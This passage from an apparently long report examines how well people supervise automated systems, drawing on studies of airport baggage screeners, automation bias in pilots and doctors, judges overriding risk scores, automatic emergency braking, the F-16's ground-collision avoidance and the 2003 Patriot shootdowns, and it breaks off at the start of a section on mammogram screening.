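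Airport screeners' performance seems to decline less over time than that of the volunteers in the clock test. Europe's 20-minute limit on reading X-ray images probably comes from vigilance research, not studies of screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners work at a simulator for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes, and found no fall in performance in either group.

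The pace of screeners' work may matter more than how long they work. In one airport's data, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute had a hit rate of 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their misses roughly doubled. The hit rate of slower screeners held steady. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites these figures and reports a four-month field study at another airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to an hour and 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. In the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed level at the average pace of 8.7 images a minute but fell at about 12. Screeners also rejected slightly fewer bags and spent slightly less time on each image as a session went on, whatever their pace.

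CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* concludes that airports should consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, at least for screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The screeners said it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes. Differences between individual screeners explained more than five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time and pace combined, so choosing and training screeners may raise hit rates more than adjusting their breaks.

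The field study supports flexible limits more than a fixed one-hour limit. The researchers told screeners to stop if they lost concentration, and the average session in the longer group lasted 35 minutes. The data for the last part of the hour therefore come mostly from people who felt able to go on.

This evidence is also less reassuring about override than about on-screen clearance, because a screener judges a new image several times a minute, while an officer supervising an automatic belt may have nothing to do for half an hour. The officer's job is closer to Mackworth's clock-watching task.

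### Rare threats and fake ones

Real threats are so rare that screeners may never see one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

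Much of this low-prevalence effect seems to be a change of threshold, in which people who rarely find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there. If the threshold was the only thing that changed in Wolfe's experiment, it rose by about 0.95 standard deviations, which would also cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to about 0.5%. That adjustment is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not if a miss is much worse, as it is when the rare item is a bomb.

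Airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, which uses the stored threat images mentioned earlier. The fakes appear in 1–4% of passengers' bags, and when a screener reports one, a message reveals that it was not real. This gives screeners more to find, and more feedback than they could get from real threats, which are too rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who miss too many of the fakes must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

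In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who scored better on the fake threats were also better at catching the real prohibited items that undercover testers carried to the checkpoint.

However, a reliable score takes hours to collect. Each screener must see about 100 fake threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. In the field study, one image in 46 had a fake threat, so a screener working at the average pace would need almost nine hours to see 100. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, which by their formula takes about 170 fake threats, or 15 hours.

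Some of the fake threats projected into screeners' images are unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The ratings implied that 34% of projected threats either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. If screeners learn to look for crude fakes, their scores will overstate how well they find real threats.

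An organisation could keep reviewers alert to a machine's mistakes in the same way, by planting wrong decisions for them to catch. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error straight afterwards might avoid this. The airport data cannot show whether this would work, because the fakes there are threats in bags, not errors by the software.

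### Checking a reliable machine less

A person supervising a machine is looking for its errors, which are rare. A more accurate machine makes fewer of them, so the supervisor gets less practice at finding them and has less reason to look.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do three flight tasks at once: keep a target centred, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges. An automatic system dealt with faults on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it failed to. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants caught only about a third of the failures when reliability was constant, but about four fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all the failures.

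Researchers call this complacency, which means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. The second experiment suggests that the cause was how people divided their attention, rather than the laziness that the word implies. They had three tasks to do and gave less attention to the one that seemed to be running well without them. An officer who supervises an automatic belt while working in another lane also has to choose how to divide their attention.

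*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to the same 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

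| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row follows by subtraction from the other two. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, against 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although checking the gauge or map would have shown the mistake. Skitka calls the misses omission errors and the wrong instructions followed commission errors. Together they make up automation bias, in which people use the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves.

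The aid still helped overall, because it was right so often. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled correctly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If those effects did not depend on how often it was wrong, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong about a fifth of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a supervisor who is there to catch the machine's few serious mistakes needs to do well when the machine is wrong, which is when students with the aid did worst.

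The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. So telling reviewers that a machine makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough if they also believe that checking is no longer their job.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues varied how often a simulated AI model was wrong. Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes, and the model drew a box around any T it found. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across six groups. When the model was right, participants almost always agreed with it. When it missed a T, or boxed the wrong shape when there was a T elsewhere, participants found the T less than 70% of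 the time at every accuracy level. Participants who had no model found it about 74% of the time.

Participants were much better at rejecting a box that the model had drawn on an image with no T than at finding a T that the model had missed. To reject a wrong box, they only had to check the shape inside it, whereas to find a missed T they had to search the whole image. Reviewers at a checkpoint should likewise find it easier to release a bag that the machine has wrongly stopped than to catch one that it has wrongly released. Participants rejected wrong boxes almost perfectly with the less accurate models, but significantly less well with the one that was right 95% of the time. The size of that drop is less certain than the contrast with missed targets, because each person saw only two such errors from the most accurate model.

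The instructions made some difference. Participants found more of the targets the model had missed when the experimenters told them that images without a T mattered most, but only if the instructions also stressed the participants' own accuracy. Changing the emphasis had little effect on how well they rejected wrong boxes.

### Adding a second person

In Skitka's second experiment, adding a second person to supervise a machine made no significant difference to how many unannounced events crews missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. The 144 students formed 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six instructions.

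A single crew member who misses 1.85 events in six has a miss rate of 31%. If two people missed events independently, they would both miss about 10% of them, or 0.6 events in six. The second person helped far less than the independent model earlier in the report would predict. One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Another is that the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment is good evidence that a busy colleague is a poor safeguard, but it did not test a second person whose only job was to check. Skitka reports that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, although it had no single pilots for comparison.

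Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Students told only that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not significantly better than ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, probably because training people to check instructions does not help when the system gives none.

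### Understanding the machine and taking over

A supervisor who notices a problem may still not understand it. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone watching an automatic plant may not have developed this feel, and has no time to develop it in an emergency. Manual skills also fade without practice, so a former expert may be clumsy when the plant is hardest to control.

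Automatic systems can hide a fault by compensating for it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an engine off San Francisco. The autopilot kept the wings level with increasing force, which the crew could not easily see. When they disconnected the autopilot, they were unprepared for the force needed to hold the aircraft level, and it fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

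Bainbridge argues that people have difficulty checking decisions that a computer makes better than they can. If the computer uses more information and works faster than its supervisor, the supervisor cannot follow its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This can catch errors that look absurd, such as a search ordered for an empty tray, but it is much less useful when a wrong decision looks as plausible as a right one.

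Uncertainty can also stop a supervisor from acting. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the controls were doing. They did not know whether the system was already correcting a fault or how intervening would interfere with the correction, so they often let problems get worse.

The last step is to make the override work. In 1994 the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up. They did not work out what the autopilot was doing, and the design at that time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

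Olson cites a study in which over 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation were about reprogramming it, and the rest were about taking manual control. A pilot can often switch the computer off but still needs it to fly the new route. Overriding should be much easier at a checkpoint, where the officer only has to cancel a search. Failures there are more likely to happen because officers don't look at the image or can't tell whether the scanner is wrong.

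### Why asking for consent is not enough

Requiring the machine to wait for approval seems to solve the problem of noticing, because nothing happens until somebody responds. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, over management by exception, in which it acts unless someone intervenes. Pilots preferred consent mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted toward exception when the task was less critical, but also when they were short of time or had a high workload, which are among the conditions in which they would be least able to supervise the machine.

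Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well requiring pilots' consent works as a check on automation. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so approved actions they should have stopped.

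In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) use "goal conflict" for a conflict in the instruction itself, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an "implementation conflict", the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

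People sometimes fail to override an automatic system because they don't notice what it has done. On some aircraft, entering a new runway into the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits the crew had programmed for the descent. This makes sense if the new approach comes from the opposite direction, but not if the aircraft is moving to a parallel runway. Olson explains that pilots check the instruments where they expect to see a change. They check that the new runway appears and have no reason to look for the missing limits.

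Poor displays made errors harder to catch. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error on it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Olson also found that pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control, and when they had low trust in the automation. The second result is harder to explain, but it means that making reviewers generally more suspicious of machines may not make them better at finding errors.

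The 2001 experiment gave pilots only management by consent, so it cannot show how they would have done under management by exception. The closest comparison is a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, in which some pilots had a system that loaded the controllers' instructions directly into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slower to correct it, and some began to look for a fault in the autopilot. The tedious work of entering instructions by hand seems to have made the other pilots read them.

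Evidence from other tasks supports this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

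That is roughly the difference between a scanner that raises an alarm and one that diverts the bag. Going from human-cleared alarms to automated decisions with override should therefore make normal work easier but overrides less reliable. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong and what happens when nobody corrects it. For example, wrongly diverting a bag usually leads to a needless search, while an aircraft that climbs when it shouldn't can collide with another.

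### Overriding a machine that was right

A reviewer can also override too much. Suppose a machine makes the right decision 90% of the time, and a reviewer reverses 10% of its decisions at random. Out of every hundred decisions, these reversals correct one and spoil nine, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right, and a reviewer has to be more selective to achieve this with a more accurate machine.

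Many American courts give judges a score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and it comes with a recommendation that the judge is free to reject. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the judges who did worse made overrides that were no better than random.

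The comparison measures how well judges prevented misconduct before trial, but judges may have other legitimate aims. It also depends on statistical estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Even so, the result is a serious objection to the assumption that human overrides must improve decisions. A court that wanted better overrides would need to measure each judge's overrides separately, because the average hides the minority of judges who override well.

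Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have chosen their overrides better. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

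The Pennsylvania workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence to question a strange score. Judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but it may mislead them. The two studies also measure different things. The Pennsylvania study compares responses to right and wrong scores, while the study of judges compares the results of overrides with the results the algorithm would have produced. Reviewers could override wrong scores more often than right ones and still make so many overrides that their results are worse than the algorithm's.

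Newer experiments with language models also find that people follow wrong advice, as older studies of automation did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. One group could see correct advice on every case, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors on three cases. Doctors with correct advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, and those with partly wrong advice scored about 73%, although all had completed a course on using AI.

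The experiment suggests that general training in AI leaves a good deal of automation bias. It does not measure how often AI misleads doctors at work, because the errors were planted and current models make fewer mistakes on cases like these. The result fits the 2026 test described earlier, in which a model's suggestions did not meaningfully help people on the questions it got wrong. In both experiments, people could reject the machine's answer but had no independent record to check it against. By contrast, the students had gauges and the child-welfare workers had files, although the students often failed to look at their gauges.

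## Warning the operator or acting first when seconds count

A driver or the pilot of a diving aircraft may have no time to check what a machine has detected. Cars and fighter jets are useful for comparing human-cleared alarms with automated decisions because engineers have built both versions of the same safety system for each. The alarm warns the operator of a collision and takes no action if the operator does not respond. The automated version brakes or climbs by itself, and the operator can override it.

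### The time budget

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary one. In the time before they collide, the sensors have to detect the obstacle, the driver or the machine has to react, and the car has to stop. If v is the car's speed, b its braking deceleration and t the reaction time, braking prevents the crash only if the reaction begins at least

T = t + v / (2b)

seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at its current speed. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and an automatic system that takes 0.2 seconds. It also assumes that a swerve of two metres takes 0.9 seconds.

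| Last moment to | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the driver | 2.4 s (33 m) before impact | 3.2 s (90 m) |
| Trigger automatic braking | 1.1 s (15 m) | 1.9 s (54 m) |
| Start slowing down | 0.9 s (12 m) | 1.7 s (48 m) |
| Start swerving | 0.9 s (12 m) | 0.9 s (25 m) |

At 100 km/h, automatic braking that starts 1.9 seconds before impact can still prevent the crash. If the car instead warns the driver at that point, the driver starts braking 12 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 87 km/h.

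Detection also takes time. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a warning comes too late even if the car detects the pedestrian instantly. An automatic system can take 0.9 seconds to detect the pedestrian and still stop the car in time.

An automatic system can wait 1.3 seconds longer than a warning system, which gives it better evidence. Most drivers who close fast on another car have seen it and will brake or steer in good time. In an invented example, 100 drivers have not yet responded at the last useful moment for a warning. One is looking at a phone, and the other 99 are attentive and about to respond, half of those remaining in each quarter of a second. A warning would sound for all 100 drivers, and only 1% of the warnings would be needed. After another 1.3 seconds, an average of about 2.7 attentive drivers would be left, so about 27% of automatic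 braking would be needed.

How long the car can wait before braking depends on its speed. At 50 km/h, the last moment to avoid a crash by braking is about the same as the last moment to avoid it by swerving, so the car can wait until the driver has almost no way to avoid the crash. At 100 km/h, the car has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the last moment to swerve, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. If the designer makes the car wait longer, braking can only make the crash less severe.

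### Crash warnings and automatic braking

The best-known comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 states for 2010–2014 to compare cars that had these optional systems with cars of the same models that did not. Cars with only a warning had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Cars with a low-speed system that braked but gave no warning had 43% fewer, and cars with both a warning and braking at higher speeds had 50% fewer.

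The difference was larger for crashes that injured someone. According to the updated figures in IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), warnings alone reduced these by 20%, and systems with automatic braking by 56%. If the cars and drivers were otherwise similar, adding automatic braking prevented about a third of the crashes that would have happened with a warning alone, and 45% of the injury crashes.

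The clearest comparison is between the low-speed system, which braked without warning the driver, and the systems that only warned. The low-speed system prevented more crashes, even though it worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h). However, the systems were on different car models, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully. More careful drivers would make every system look more effective than it is, but they would explain the difference between braking and warning only if the most careful buyers chose braking.

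A much larger study comes from a partnership between the US government and carmakers, run by the non-profit MITRE. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Overall, cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*.

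Versions that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. This is probably partly because the car may have much less time to react to a person stepping off a kerb than to a queue of traffic.

### When the car brakes for nothing

In most cars, the driver can cancel automatic braking by pressing hard on the accelerator or steering sharply, but by then the car has already begun to slow. If the brakes come on fully and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to cancel them, the car will have slowed by 43 km/h.

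A late override can still prevent a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, when the first car's automatic system brakes hard for no reason, and both drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. If the first driver cancels the braking, the second car can slow to match the first car's speed with about 10 metres to spare. Without the override, the first car brakes to a stop and the second one hits it.

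False braking is particularly worrying in trucks, which can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). In Land Line's *NHTSA*, truckers have reported that overpass shadows or guardrails on a curve set off the brakes. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, covering 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open, and another truck maker, Paccar, recently issued a recall over automatic braking. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after the brakes came on for no reason. The driver could have cancelled the braking, but that would not have straightened the truck once it had jackknifed.

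Land Line belongs to a truckers' association that opposes mandatory automatic braking and so has reason to stress such cases. The eighteen complaints also can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because drivers do not report every false activation and the complaints do not come with a count of miles driven. They do show that false braking happens and is sometimes dangerous.

The US braking rule makes the conflict between preventing crashes and avoiding false braking harder to avoid. The rule, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to have both a warning and automatic braking. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically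 when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

The carmakers' trade group said the rule would frustrate drivers. It sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. The complaint about frustration is plausible at high speeds, because a car that must stop short of a stationary vehicle at 62 mph has to brake while an attentive driver could still steer around it.

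On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. High speed leaves less time to wait for better evidence, and darkness makes detection harder. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* refers to a notice of proposed rulemaking, so NHTSA has yet to make a final decision, although some trade publications describe the extension as settled. Nearly all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must perform.

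### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

Three quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older F-16s had only a warning that told the pilot to pull up. A pilot who flew with it writes in Fighter Sweep that it usually sounded late or at very low altitude and gave a number of false alarms.

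A warning, however good, is also useless to an unconscious pilot. Hard turns can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out, sometimes with the aircraft pointing at the ground. In the earlier formulas, the share of alarms that the reviewer (here, the pilot) examines in time is then zero.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's position and path with the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. To decide when the system should act, engineers had pilots dive toward the ground at many angles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time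 remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover alone but early enough for the computer.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the designers ranked avoiding false activations above saving the aircraft when they set the requirements. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an unwanted climb could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots would probably also switch off a system that kept interfering, and so lose its protection.

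According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, flight testers carried out more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. They also flew low over the desert to check for unwanted climbs. On the final flight, the system did not activate even though an engineer on board could see dirt rising from the desert floor.

The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick, but has little time to decide. NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that it usually takes control for a second or less. Senior officers were harder to convince, but Skoog recalled pilots saying that if they were confused enough to get that close to the ground, they wanted the system to "take me out of the loop".

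The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Air Combat Command describes one case in which a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 G and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb while the instructor watched from another jet. In two other cases, the pilots regained consciousness during the climb and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have been too late on their own.

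We have no comparison of crash rates like the one for cars, but individual saves are unusually convincing because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. The counts do not measure how often the system has made aircraft climb unnecessarily in service. The low-level tests are reassuring about that, although they cannot cover everything pilots do over many years.

The same timing may not work in other aircraft. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for such a system in the near future. Airliners are typically limited to about 2.5 G. One G of any pull-up supports the aircraft's weight, so a fighter at 5 G has 4 G left for changing direction, while an airliner at 2.5 G has 1.5 G. At the same speed and dive angle, the airliner would lose about 2.7 times as much height in the recovery. An automatic system would therefore have to act earlier,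 when it is harder to tell a dangerous descent from a normal one.

In tests of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for small civilian aircraft, over 30% of flights had unnecessary activations, especially around airports, where aircraft routinely descend toward the ground. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that researchers have given this problem too little attention.

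### The Patriot missile in 2003

Good timing is not enough when an automatic action can kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise a launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says the Army's first instructions were not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missile attacks were too fast and complex for operators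 to control each step.

In the Tornado's case, the crew launched the missile themselves. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, because its descent fitted very broad criteria and it did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

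A minute is 40 times the reaction time in the braking example, so lack of time does not fully explain the mistake. The crew had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The American inquiry found that they had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

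After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. About a week and a half later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile but did find the F/A-18.

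The standby setting appeared to require consent, but the order that satisfied this requirement had an effect on the machine that the officer did not intend. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch, which was technically possible. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the board knew by then that the track was false and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

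Patriot's overall record shows how few errors can make such a system unacceptable. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is a PPV of 82%, far above that of any airport detector discussed earlier. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. It also counted about 41,000 friendly flights, of which Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. At that ratio of missiles to flights, a PPV of 99% would have required no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 flights.

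Waiting longer would probably have saved the Tornado, much as it spares attentive drivers unnecessary braking, but it would also have given a real missile more time to reach the battery. An F-16 pilot regains control about a second after an unnecessary climb, and most drivers can speed up again after false braking. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but only if they recognise the mistake before it hits. Acting late makes false actions rarer in all three systems, but the few that remain are tolerable only if their effects are brief and reversible, or if failing to act would be worse.

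A general who asked for a review after the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The complacency described in the last section contributed to the shootdowns, but Hawley traces it to earlier decisions. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, yet the Army neither fully fixed the fault nor covered it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system.

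After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and banned the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get permission. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, and Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that they needed to stop.

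## Letting the machine clear the cases it finds harmless

Unlike drivers and missile crews, who have too little time for each decision, radiologists and security officers in screening programmes can usually examine any one item properly. But they have far too many items, nearly all of them harmless. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. Automatic clearance therefore saves the most work, because nobody looks at the items it clears.

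### What clearance saves and what it loses

The hypothetical airport scanner from earlier flags 90 of the 100 dangerous bags, and officers can review everything it flags in 21 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 bags at the same pace would take 417 hours. If officers spent the 21 hours on bags picked at random, they would see about five dangerous ones instead of 90.

The price is the ten dangerous bags that the scanner passes. Even perfect officers cannot lift the checkpoint's hit rate above the scanner's 90%.

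The scanner releases 10% of the dangerous bags. This is a more useful figure than the share of released bags that are dangerous, which is ten in 94,915, or about one in 9,500. That share would be low even if the scanner released bags at random, because only one in 1,000 bags is dangerous.

Clearance also changes the mix of bags that officers see. The base rate in their queue is the scanner's PPV, 1.8%, eighteen times the rate among all bags. That probably helps, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are less rare. However, the harmless bags that remain are the ones that looked suspicious to the scanner, so they are harder to judge. An officer's hit rate and false-alarm rate on all bags are therefore poor predictors of that officer's rates after clearance.

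### Who reads a low-risk mammogram

Breast screening has the best data on these effects. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). Researchers have tried several ways of adding AI to this routine that give people very different roles, but reports often call them all "triage" or "AI-supported screening".

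| Study | Scans that AI rates as low-risk | Scans that AI rates as suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI (Sweden) | One radiologist reads them | Two radiologists read them with AI support |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Two radiologists read them, and may see a "normal" label | Two radiologists read them, and may get an alert if they find nothing |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists read them | Two radiologists read them, and AI can also send them to a group discussion |
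| AITIC (Spain) | Nobody reads them | Two radiologists read them with AI support |

Only the Spanish design is automatic clearance. In ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, AI acted as an extra reader whose results the radiologists could not see. An extra reader can catch cancers that both radiologists miss, but it adds work. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an additional AI read found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. (A recall is an invitation to come back for more tests.)

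### One radiologist instead of two

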